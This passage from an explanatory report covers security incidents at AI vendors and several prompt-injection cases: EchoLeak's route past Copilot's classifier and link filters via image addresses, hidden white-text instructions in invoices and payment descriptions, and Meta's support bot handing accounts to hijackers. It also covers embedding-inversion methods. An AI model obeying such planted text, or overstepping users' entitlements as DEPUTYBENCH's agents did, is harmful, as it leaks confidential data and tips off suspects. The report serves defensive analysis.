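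CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* lists CodeWall's own post as its only report. But Price says that McKinsey's team read and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date, and the firm didn't dispute any of the totals in its statement to The Stack. The flaw was certainly real. The totals are probably about right as counts of what an intruder could have reached, but there is no good evidence that anyone copied the data in bulk.

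### An ordinary flaw in an AI system

Rajat Rai, the security director quoted in The Stack, said that this "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core", and Kiledjian calls it a conventional failure on a platform that happens to run AI. They are right about the cause. The same mistakes would have exposed a hotel's booking system, and the fixes would have been the same. A security chief who worries about exotic attacks on language models while leaving 22 endpoints open has the wrong priorities. Ordinary flaws can still be hard to find, though, if Price is right about how long testers missed this one.

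Both critics accept that the consequences are less ordinary. Rai went too far in calling the writable prompts a class of risk for which traditional security frameworks have no category, because protecting data from unauthorised changes has been a basic aim of information security for decades. Older compliance software can also keep its rules in a database, and someone who raised a reporting threshold there could hide payments too. But a threshold has a predictable effect that a tester can check in minutes. A sentence in a system prompt can change how a model handles one client and nothing else, and a tester who didn't know which client to ask about would probably miss it.

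AI assistants also produce a lot of new text and audio for companies to store. Wharton's article compares Lilli with Sears Home Services, a US repair company, where the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases with no password. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI chatbots and voice agents. Some recordings ran for hours, and some captured household noise after the call ended. Leaving a database open is an even simpler mistake than SQL injection, but here it exposed people's voices and conversations in their homes.

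### CreditNirvana: when the AI makes the calls

An Indian case involved data closer to that used in compliance work. CreditNirvana collects overdue loans for lenders, partly through AI agents that phone borrowers. Collecting debts is not a legal duty, so this isn't compliance AI either, but the platform holds identity documents and credit reports. Its owner, Perfios, also has a compliance business. According to Entrepreneur India's *Perfios Acquires AI-Driven Debt Management Firm Credit Nirvana* (2025), Perfios had recently bought Clari5, which makes software for managing financial crime. Gothi (2025), in *CreditNirvana launches Maestro for AI debt collection*, describes a newer CreditNirvana product that combines phone calls, field visits, settlements and legal action on one platform.

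In May 2026 the independent researcher Eaton Zveare reported two flaws in CreditNirvana's systems to CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team. David (2026) explains in *AI Debt Collection Flaws* that the AI call centre's web page contained a secret key in code that every visitor's browser downloaded, so the login screen protected nothing. This exposed 315,000 recorded calls with customers of one lender, Aditya Birla Capital Finance, along with transcripts, analysis and the AI's recommended next step for each borrower. The main collections platform accepted a username without checking that the user had logged in, which exposed 6.6 million accounts, some with identity cards and full credit reports. The flaws' official severity scores were 8.7 and 9.3 out of 10. CreditNirvana fixed both on 2 June, the day it learned of them.

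The evidence is firmer here than for Lilli. CERT-In asked Zveare for a video demonstrating the flaws and later published an official notice, in which it confirmed that the first flaw let an outsider fetch recordings and transcripts. The totals come from Zveare and, like CodeWall's, count what an intruder could have reached. David found no report of anyone else using the flaws, but unreported use is possible.

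The call centre's dashboards also included tools for running AI calling campaigns and a registry for managing every agent on the platform, so an intruder might have been able to direct the agents as well as read their records. When someone tampers with Lilli, the altered answer goes to a consultant, who may notice that it is odd. A collection agent, however, talks directly to a borrower, who is expecting a call about the debt and would have little reason to question a new account number for payment. An intruder who had also read the transcripts would know what the borrower had promised on the last call.

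## Fireworks AI: one vendor's breach reaches Uber, Notion and Cursor

In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for other businesses. By mid-November, three of its clients had traced thefts of their data to Fireworks: the ride-hailing company Uber, the workplace software company Notion, and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Unlike McKinsey and CreditNirvana, which had flaws in their own systems, these companies were exposed through a supplier, which most Uber drivers had probably never heard of.

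### What an inference provider holds

Inference, or running a trained model to get an answer, needs expensive specialised computers, so many companies pay a provider to do it for them. Bordeaux notes in *Fireworks AI* that companies train models only periodically but pay for inference continually, and that the cost grows with use. Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run. It has more than 10,000 clients, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026.

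A provider that only answered requests could discard each one after replying. Fireworks' ordinary inference service does this by default, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's bulletins. The practice is called zero data retention. Fireworks found no sign that the intruders had seen live prompts or answers.

But clients also buy services that depend on stored data. To adapt a model to its own work, a client uploads a dataset of examples, and the provider keeps unfinished versions of the model during training. Some clients had also given Fireworks API keys and tokens for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model does a task, presumably because the tests had to call other services. Fireworks stored these keys and tokens as environment variables, settings a program reads when it starts. Other clients kept their data in their own cloud accounts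 and gave Fireworks a key to access it.

### Two intrusions in October

On 6 October Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. It hasn't said how the intruder got them. In its first bulletin, on 9 October, the company reported that the intruder had reached secrets stored for evaluation jobs in a limited number of client accounts. David (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the company had no evidence at the time that the intruder had accessed clients' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

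A month later, in a bulletin dated 9 November, the company added account and billing information to its list of affected data. For a smaller set of clients, it also added datasets and incomplete models. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had joined the investigation before the bulletin was written.

The same bulletin described another intrusion. On 23 October an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines had a security incident. The next day an intruder used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program, which, according to the bulletin, "led to additional customer data impact" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks detected this the same day and says that no intruder got into its client-facing systems after 25 October. A person familiar with the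 matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

Development machines are for building and testing software, so clients might reasonably assume that their data isn't stored on them or reachable from them. Clients might not even know about the hosting company. In the carpenter's case, the equivalent chain would run from her bank to the vendor of the drafting tool, then to the vendor's inference provider, and then to the company that rents machines to that provider. The bank chose only the vendor, but a break-in at the last company could still reach her file if a copy of it or a key to it was on those machines.

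Fireworks blames a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) cautions that this is Fireworks' own claim. The trade does exist. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant have seen stolen access run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and Greig quotes their finding that the thieves mainly look for tokens and credentials. If Fireworks is right, the intruders came for computing power and took drivers' licences because they were there, and a firm that estimates its risk by asking who would want its data would have overlooked them.

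### Uber: a permitted account reads 149,346 people's data

Uber had built a cloud store so that Fireworks could work on its data. According to a notice Uber filed in Iowa, the intruder entered that store on 7 October using Fireworks' credentials. Fireworks had found the misuse a day earlier, so at least one stolen credential still worked. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection at once (Lilly, 2026, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*). The intruder got images of driving licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

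Fireworks therefore warned Uber on the same day that it published a bulletin reporting no evidence of access to clients' datasets. The warning and the bulletin could both be accurate, since the data store belonged to Uber and the bulletin may have covered only data in Fireworks' own systems. Another client, reassured by the bulletin, might never have checked the data stores that Fireworks' keys could open.

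The latest count of people affected is 149,346 across the United States, including 2,999 in Iowa. Early reports gave a much smaller number. Stan (2026), in *Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack*, counted 7,870 from notices in only three states: South Carolina (3,430), Massachusetts (2,567) and Rhode Island (1,873). Uber had also notified people in California and Illinois without giving a count. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*, found the 149,346 total in a Texas filing dated 13 November, two days before Stan's article appeared.

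Nobody has explained why an inference provider needed drivers' licences. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) mentions both the images and information extracted from them. If Fireworks did the extraction, Uber was probably using a model to read the documents, which would be close to the identity checks that compliance AI performs. In that case, the store would also have held the model's results next to its inputs.

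Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to the store, but told regulators that "no alerts were triggered" because the intruders used Fireworks' own credentials (Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026) reproduces the report). This is easy to believe, because such alerts typically flag unknown accounts, repeated failed passwords, or attempts to open a folder without permission. Fireworks' account was a known one, and it had permission to read every file the intruders took.

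The account's activity may still have been unusual. Suppose Fireworks' software normally read 500 new licences a day, once each. An intruder who copied all 149,346 in a day would have read about 300 times as many, and most would have been files the software had finished with long before. A check on volume, or on rereading old files, would catch that. A check on where the login came from, or on whether a person's credential was being used for work that only a program normally did, might also catch it. Uber hasn't published its access records, so it is unclear which of these checks would have worked.

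All of these checks have weaknesses. An intruder who kept to 500 files a day would pass the volume check, though the theft would then take ten months. Fireworks might sometimes have a good reason to reread the whole archive, such as after changing models, and people soon ignore an alert that goes off each time. An intruder working from Fireworks' own machines, as one did on 24 October, would appear to log in from the right place. Copying 150,000 images can take less than an hour, so unless the check blocks the account automatically, they may all be copied before anyone reads the alert.

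Uber says that the stolen credentials opened none of its other systems. It had evidently given Fireworks access to only one data store, which limited its loss.

### Notion: chats kept for a usage report

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify people's conversations with Notion's AI for a feature called Insights, which showed client organisations how their staff used it. The thieves got chat transcripts from the Insights work. These were copies made for that analysis and were of no further use to the people who had written the chats.

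Notion (2026) has published a timeline. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told it that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Fireworks confirmed the final list on 8 November, and Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November.

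Deleting the data was sensible, but it could only protect against later theft, and it may not have removed every copy. Notion analysed the affected transcripts using a dataset that Fireworks handed over on 8 November, four days after the deletion. Fireworks had presumably preserved or recovered that copy for its investigation, which is a good reason to keep one, but Notion had evidently deleted only the data it could see.

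The damage appears to be limited. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and for the great majority of those, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the results of tool calls, which is the material an assistant fetches from other programs. But the text of a chat can still identify people. If an analyst asked an assistant to tidy up a paragraph about the carpenter, the transcript would contain her name, and removing the analyst's name would not protect her. Notion acknowledges this risk by advising affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

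### Cursor: from old records to a tampered extension

Cursor's AI agents write and change software. A trace is the stored record of an agent's session, which can include what the agent read, the commands it ran and their output. Cursor kept traces to train models, which its terms allowed for customers who had not turned on Privacy Mode. It shared some of these traces with Fireworks through a cloud storage bucket. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an intruder got from that bucket to Cursor's users.

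The intruder obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied the bucket. The traces in it were mostly from 2025, and a small number contained credentials that Cursor had failed to redact. Starting with these, the intruder entered several online services that Cursor used for its own business and found archived source code, customer support messages, contact details, summaries of agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team. A credential stolen from Cursor's internal data let the intruder write to the cache that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons.

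On 29 October the intruder put malicious copies of Claude Code, an extension made by the AI company Anthropic, in the marketplace. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, they were there from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users might have received them. Anthropic's own extension had no flaw, and the public registry from which the marketplace takes its extensions never held the malicious version.

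Fireworks' key was read-only, so the intruder couldn't use it to change anything in the bucket. But the bucket contained other keys, and at least one credential found later in the intrusion gave write access. A bank that gave a vendor read-only access to its logs would face the same risk if those logs contained a password for the case system, yet it might well record the vendor's access as low-risk.

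Credentials end up in traces because agents need them to do their work. An agent asked to fix a database has to log in to it, and a full record of the session includes the login. Audit automation tools have the same problem when they use a client's credentials to inspect its systems and log what they did. Developers use software to find and mask credentials, but it works best on keys with a recognisable format and may miss a password in the middle of a sentence.

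Even very good redaction may not be enough. Suppose software removes 99.9% of the 10,000 credentials in an archive, leaving ten. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of still working when a thief finds it, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Cursor reports that fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode had traces in the bucket and that less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. These small shares are reassuring for the average customer, but they are a poor guide to how far the intruder could get, since that depended on the most powerful working credential and not on the number of people affected.

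If the useful credentials were as old as most of the traces, they had kept working for most of a year or longer. Replacing credentials every few months would have made the old traces far less dangerous, even if nobody had redacted them. Cursor has since replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, started scanning more of its data for secrets, and restricted where its service providers' credentials work. Where that restriction applies, a stolen credential is useless from an unfamiliar network.

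### What the vendor holds and what its keys open

These cases suggest that a client could lose everything the vendor holds for it, plus everything of the client's that the vendor's keys can open. Notion's loss came from data that Fireworks held. Uber's licences were in Uber's own cloud store, so a list of the files it had sent to Fireworks might not have included them.

In Cursor's case, the client has to repeat the sum. It starts with what the vendor holds, adds every store the vendor's keys open, searches those stores for more credentials, adds whatever those open, and continues until it finds nothing new. For Uber this takes one step, if the credentials did indeed open nothing else. For Cursor it takes at least three: from the key to the bucket, from the bucket to the internal services, and from those services to the marketplace. In practice no company can finish this, because it doesn't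 know about all the credentials in its own records. Searching for them is still worthwhile, since removing one cuts off access to everything it leads to. David similarly advises companies that use AI vendors to ask what the vendor holds and what else it can reach. He argues that neither zero data retention nor a SOC 2 report, an auditor's report on a vendor's security controls, shows this.

No public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses. According to the dates Uber gave, its loss happened in the first incident. Cursor's key could have been among the secrets stored for evaluation jobs, or the intruder could have found it elsewhere at Fireworks. Notion hasn't said which intrusion exposed its chats. In the bulletin's account of 24 October, Fireworks refers to "the unauthorized third party", which seems to mean the earlier intruder, but Bloomberg reported that the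 company gave no information about who was responsible for the later breach. Several groups may also have been involved in a single theft, since Google's researchers found that some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand over to others who sell the access. Whether there was one intrusion or several matters to the clients mainly when they decide which keys to replace, and the safe choice is to replace them all.

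### How long each client took to find out

The dates below come from the companies' own notices, all for 2026.

| Client | Intruder reached the data | Client learned of it | Client cut Fireworks' access | Client told regulators or customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 7 October | 9 October | 9 October | Filed notices on 10 November |
| Notion | Not disclosed | 2 November for test data, 6 November for possible customer data | By the morning of 3 November | 9 November |
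| Cursor | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but no later than 29 October | Not disclosed | 29 and 30 October |

Uber and Notion acted within a day of hearing from Fireworks, and acting faster would not have protected the stolen data. But Fireworks didn't warn Notion until 27 days after discovering the first intrusion, or nine days after discovering the second, depending on which one exposed the chats.

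Some of that delay may have been hard to avoid. A vendor can know that someone has misused a credential long before it works out whose files they opened, and Fireworks' first answer to Notion, that only test data was involved, was incomplete. But a vendor can warn its clients before it finishes that work. Had Fireworks told all of them on 6 October to suspend its keys, and had Uber done so that day, the intruder would have been locked out of Uber's store on the 7th. The warning would also have interrupted service for thousands of clients, most of whom had probably lost nothing. A contract that requires notice only of a confirmed loss of the client's own data lets the vendor decide whether to warn earlier.

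Cursor's case is less clear. Its own monitoring detected the intruder, but the company hasn't said when, what activity revealed them, or whether Fireworks had already warned it. The intruder may have been easier to detect at Cursor than at Uber, because moving between internal services with assorted stolen credentials looks less like normal use than a vendor's account reading a vendor's files. Even so, the malicious extension stayed up for 11 hours. The intruder tried again on 1 November, and Cursor blocked the attempt.

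The people whose data was stolen were the last to be told. Uber filed its notices 34 days after the theft, and drivers in states that had published no count could not have known from early news reports how many others were affected. Cursor's customers could replace an exposed key within minutes, but drivers can't change their date of birth, and getting a new licence doesn't remove images of the old one from circulation.

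## EchoLeak: an assistant with wide access made to leak data

The intruders who reached Uber's and Cursor's data through Fireworks used stolen credentials. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that required none. An attacker only had to e-mail somebody at the target company. Aim's research team, Aim Labs, named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and it answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, files and chats. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to the paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

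EchoLeak used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads. This works because a language model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's question and any documents found by a search as one long text, and cannot reliably distinguish commands from other text. Researchers call the attack indirect when the attacker never uses the tool, as was the case here.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection, the flaw in Lilli, by sending the database its commands and its data separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation for language models, because their instructions and data can both be ordinary sentences. An e-mail asking a colleague to gather the latest project figures looks normal, but an assistant that reads it may carry out the request itself.

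### From an e-mail to a leak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account. The attacker's e-mail contained instructions worded as if for its recipient and never mentioned AI, so it got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. The instructions entered the model's context, the text it works from, only if the user asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieved the e-mail. They then sat alongside internal documents. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by writing one long e-mail that covered many everyday office topics.

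The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the user's browser tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker. Microsoft had two further safeguards against this. One removed outside links from answers but missed some link formats. The other let the browser load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would forward the request to an outside site. The e-mail also kept Copilot from citing it as a source, so the user would have seen a broken image at most.

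Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the user didn't have to click on anything or even open the e-mail, though they did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the e-mail. Each answer could leak only what was in Copilot's context, such as the conversation so far and the documents fetched for the question, which is much less than everything the user could open. But the search selects whatever is relevant, so a question about a planned merger would retrieve the merger papers.

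Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft's disclosure, covered in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, reported no known attacks, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reported no later case as of August 2026. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked on a product in use, not because it had victims. Any victims would probably not have noticed an attack, but Microsoft was in the best position to look for misuse because the requests would have gone through its own service.

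Researchers have since found similar flaws. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) describes two business products whose agents could leak company data after reading text a stranger had entered in a public form. Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, which worked through a specially written link. Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

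### The confused deputy

In EchoLeak, Copilot could read the documents because its user could, and an access log would have recorded an employee's assistant reading that employee's files. No data store was open to outsiders, unlike in the Lilli case, where an outsider could reach a database that should have been closed.

Some attacks of this kind are even harder for the victim's employer to detect. ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, let an attacker use hidden text in an e-mail to make ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and send out what it found. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's computers, so the employer's monitoring might not have recorded it.

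The size of such a theft is also harder to estimate. Investigators can count the rows in a stolen database, but what leaks through an assistant depends on what its users asked while the assistant could retrieve the hostile text. This method is also slow, because a web address holds only a limited amount of text. A stolen key would work better for taking 150,000 driving licences, but a thief might prefer the malicious e-mail for finding out whether a bank was investigating a particular company.

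Computer scientists have a much older term, "confused deputy", for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original example in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save certain output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it didn't check whose authority it was using. Ravia similarly compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with more rights than the person who started it.

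A case with actual victims came to light in June 2026, when hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link them to a new e-mail address. The bot was able to change the address on users' accounts, and it did so for people who didn't own them. The hackers said the trick failed on accounts that required a second login step, according to Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, because the hackers had simply asked. The bot was still a confused deputy, and better detection of hidden instructions would not have helped.

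Honest requests can cause the same problem. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether AI agents check that users are entitled to what they ask for. In one example, an employee asks an accounts-payable agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows the agent to open the recipient's confidential bank record only if the recipient has passed verification. Each task has two versions, which differ only in one fact in the company's records that makes the request allowed or forbidden. An agent passes only if it does the work in the allowed version and causes no harm in the forbidden one.

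The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of 100 such pairs. In the forbidden versions, 78.3% of the violations came from opening protected information too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by agents that had gathered enough evidence. An agent could therefore commit a violation by reading the bank details too early, even if it then correctly refused the payment. On 12 separate tasks of this kind, telling four models which checks to make raised their success rates to between 97% and 100%. A bank could easily write such checks into a tool's instructions. But Zhao and Lin assumed that the company's records were trustworthy, so their results don't show whether the checks would work against a document written to defeat them.

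### A hostile invoice

An office assistant could ignore e-mails from strangers with some loss of usefulness, but an anti-money-laundering tool has to read what the people under investigation write, because their invoices, contracts and explanations are the evidence.

Suppose a timber merchant receives €60,000 from abroad and the bank's monitoring tool raises an alert. The bank asks for the invoice, and the merchant uploads a PDF. The tool, which works on behalf of an analyst, can read the merchant's file and the case notes, which record the analyst's suspicion that the foreign buyer is a shell company. It can also recommend closing an alert and e-mail customers to ask for missing papers.

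The PDF contains white text on a white background, which the analyst can't see but the software extracts. It is worded like a note to office staff, with a claim that the bank's trade desk has already verified the shipment and a request that any further query to the merchant should list all open points on the account.

The tool gives the model the invoice and the case notes together. The model may repeat the claim about the trade desk in its summary and recommend closing the alert. It may also e-mail the merchant for shipping papers and, as requested, include the suspicion about the buyer. If the e-mail goes out without review, the bank has tipped off a suspect, and the merchant has obtained part of a file he had no right to read.

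Willison (2025) argues that an AI system can leak in this way whenever it combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. A monitoring tool needs the first two, so the bank would have to control the third, for instance by having the analyst approve every e-mail. That would probably stop the leak, but it would do nothing about the false claim.

The merchant also has two advantages over a stranger attacking Copilot. He doesn't have to guess what the analyst will ask, because the tool must open his invoice to do its job, and he can try more than once. If the bank's defences stop 98% of hostile invoices and he sends 50, each with an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. But every failed attempt leaves hidden instructions in a document he gave to his own bank, which would be damning evidence if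 anyone found them. Software can look for hidden text by comparing what it extracts from a PDF with what is visible on the page, though this check would miss instructions written in visible text.

### Tests at banks and a medical vendor

In July 2026 a security firm tested a similar attack on its own business bank's AI chatbot. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an invoice PDF containing hidden white text. When a user uploaded it and asked the chatbot to add the payee, the chatbot's answer included code that ran in the user's browser and could act within the logged-in banking session. In the demonstration the code only fetched the user's e-mail address, but the firm found that little besides the bank's extra login checks would have prevented more serious harm. The testers also hid instructions in the references of two one-cent transfers, but this test was less convincing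 because they repeated some of the instructions in the user's question. The bank fixed the flaw two days after receiving the report.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a controlled phishing test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attack needed only one transfer of €0.02, with text in the payment description. When a customer asked Bunq's assistant about recent transactions, the text made it display a fake request to log in again. Bunq's filters had missed the text, which looked harmless by itself. No customer data was stolen, and Bunq has since fixed the problem. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents. A launderer could use a payment description in the same way to put text in front of a monitoring tool.

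The closest case with regulated data is an assistant that writes up doctors' appointments for more than two million patients a week in several countries. HiddenLayer, another AI security company, reported in *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) that hidden instructions in an imported medical record could make the model exploit a flaw in the service that created its PDFs. This exposed the vendor's cloud credentials and all transcripts from the previous two weeks, which would be around four million appointments at that volume. EchoLeak was limited to what one user could read, but here a single document could expose every client's data, because the PDF service treated the model's output as safe and had access to the vendor's secrets.

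Despite its title, HiddenLayer's page describes something the company's own researchers found and reports no theft by anyone else. It doesn't name the vendor, so outsiders can't check the account, and it ends with an offer to demonstrate HiddenLayer's product. The attack chain is plausible, since it combines prompt injection with an ordinary flaw much as Positive Security did, but HiddenLayer is the only source for the figures.

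### Filtering by permission, before or after the search

Many companies try to control what an assistant reveals through permission-aware retrieval, in which the search gives the model only passages that the user is allowed to read. For example, if the carpenter's case belongs to one analyst and a colleague without access to it asks the tool about cash deposits in the building trade, the search should leave out passages from that case.

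The tool can filter passages before it searches. Each passage in the index has a label stating who may read it, and the tool searches only the passages the colleague may read. This works if the labels are right. When the bank transfers a case to another analyst, it has to change the label on every passage from that case, and until it does, the previous analyst can still find them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of protection for retrieval systems. In one study, permission checks inside the database cut leaks between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. In another, defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong.

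Alternatively, the tool can search everything and remove forbidden passages before the model sees them. This is easier to add to an existing product, but the search has already fetched the carpenter's file, so a single bug in the filter would let it through to the model. The filter may also leave too few passages. If the search returns the 20 best matches and 18 come from other analysts' cases, the colleague gets only two, even if many permitted passages ranked lower.

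Test results for this second method seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which filtering after the search exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, whereas in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) it kept every forbidden item from the model. The most likely explanation is that the first figure counts what the search fetched before the filter ran. An unfiltered search in the second experiment gave a similar figure, putting forbidden items into 82% of the texts prepared for the model. In the same experiment, checking permissions first retrieved permitted material as often as filtering afterwards did.

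*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers filtering after the search insufficient on its own. It recommends filtering by label first, keeping the later filter as a backup, and using a separate index for the most restricted material. At a bank, finished suspicious activity reports would be obvious candidates for the separate index.

An assistant's answer may be seen by people other than the person who asked, so *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that a tool check every recipient's permissions before it gives the model any text. With this check, the model would have written the timber merchant's e-mail without the case notes, which he has no right to see. But the check only covers recipients the tool can identify. In EchoLeak, the attacker was not on any list of recipients, because the data left through the address of an image.

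Neither kind of filter would have stopped EchoLeak, because both check whether the user may read a passage and not whether an attacker could have written it. The user was entitled to read the attacker's e-mail and the internal documents, so both would have passed. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about documents with a low security classification, which almost anyone is allowed to read and an attacker may have written.

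### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

One way to use that information is to mark outside text and instruct the model not to obey anything in it, as Reddy and Gujral suggest. This takes little effort, but it relies on the model to follow one instruction and ignore another. They also mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside e-mails from Copilot in some situations. A tool that exists to examine customers' documents can rarely use such an option.

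A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the invoice but has no access to case notes, e-mail or any other tool. It returns a few fixed fields, such as the amount, date and supplier, and the second model sees only those. An instruction can't fit in a field that accepts only a date, but it might fit in the description of the goods, which an analyst may need to judge whether the price makes sense.

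Another approach puts the limits outside the model, where ordinary software checks each action against fixed rules, so persuasive text doesn't affect the check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines one such system, Progent, which also uses a language model to update its rules. This makes the rules more flexible but gives attackers a model to manipulate again. Progent's developers tested attacks on that component.

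In tests such as *AutoDojo* (2026), defences could stop standard attacks, but attackers who adapted to those defences still sometimes succeeded. One filter also made the agent much less useful.

In the timber merchant's case, the bank could set a rule that once the tool has opened a customer's document, it can't send anything outside the bank or close an alert until an analyst approves. The rule would apply even if the invoice completely misled the model. But almost every case contains a customer's document, so analysts would have to approve almost every such action, and their approval would give little protection if they clicked through without checking or saw only the model's summary.

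## What can be recovered from embeddings and trained models

In most of the cases so far, attackers reached material that anyone could read, such as pictures, chats and documents. But a thief may steal only the embeddings from a search index, or only a model that a vendor trained on its clients' records. Neither looks like customer data, since an embedding is a row of several hundred numbers or more and a model is a file with billions of them. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that embeddings inherently protect privacy because they keep a text's meaning but lose its wording.

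Many operators store the original passages next to the embeddings, as McKinsey apparently did with Lilli, so it hardly matters whether the text can be recovered from the embeddings. Other companies keep the two apart, for example by sending only embeddings to an outside database company and keeping the documents in-house, or by backing up an index without its source files. The text is then safe only if nobody can turn the embeddings back into words.

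### Turning an embedding back into text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of embedding inversion, which means reconstructing a text from its embedding. The embedding model itself only turns text into embeddings, but anyone with access to it can run it as often as they like, and the method relies on this.

Suppose a thief steals the embedding of the analyst's note in the carpenter's case, *customer says the cash came from a barn conversion, no invoices seen*. The thief knows which embedding model the tool used and has bought access to it, as any developer can. A language model trained on millions of public texts and their embeddings makes a first guess at the note, perhaps *the client says the money was for building work and has no receipts*. The thief embeds this guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding.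 A second language model takes the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text. The thief embeds the new text and repeats the process until the match stops improving.

The match is usually measured by cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. If e is the stolen embedding and φ is the embedding model, the thief looks for the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e). Different texts almost never share an embedding, so a thief who finds a text with a similarity of 1 can be almost certain that it is the original.

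Morris and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia passages of about 25 words (32 tokens). The first guesses had an average similarity of 0.91, but none was exactly right. Twenty rounds of correction recovered 40% of the passages word for word. Fifty rounds, with several candidate texts kept at each round, recovered 92%. Recovery rates were lower for other texts and embedding models.

| Texts | Embedding model | Length | Recovered exactly |
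|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages (Morris and colleagues) | GTR | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Web passages (Morris and colleagues) | OpenAI ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 61% |
| Web passages (Morris and colleagues) | OpenAI ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8% |
| Clinical notes (Morris and colleagues) | GTR | 32 tokens | 26% |
| Health-related prompts (Elaasar and Lopes) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
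| General prompts (Elaasar and Lopes) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |

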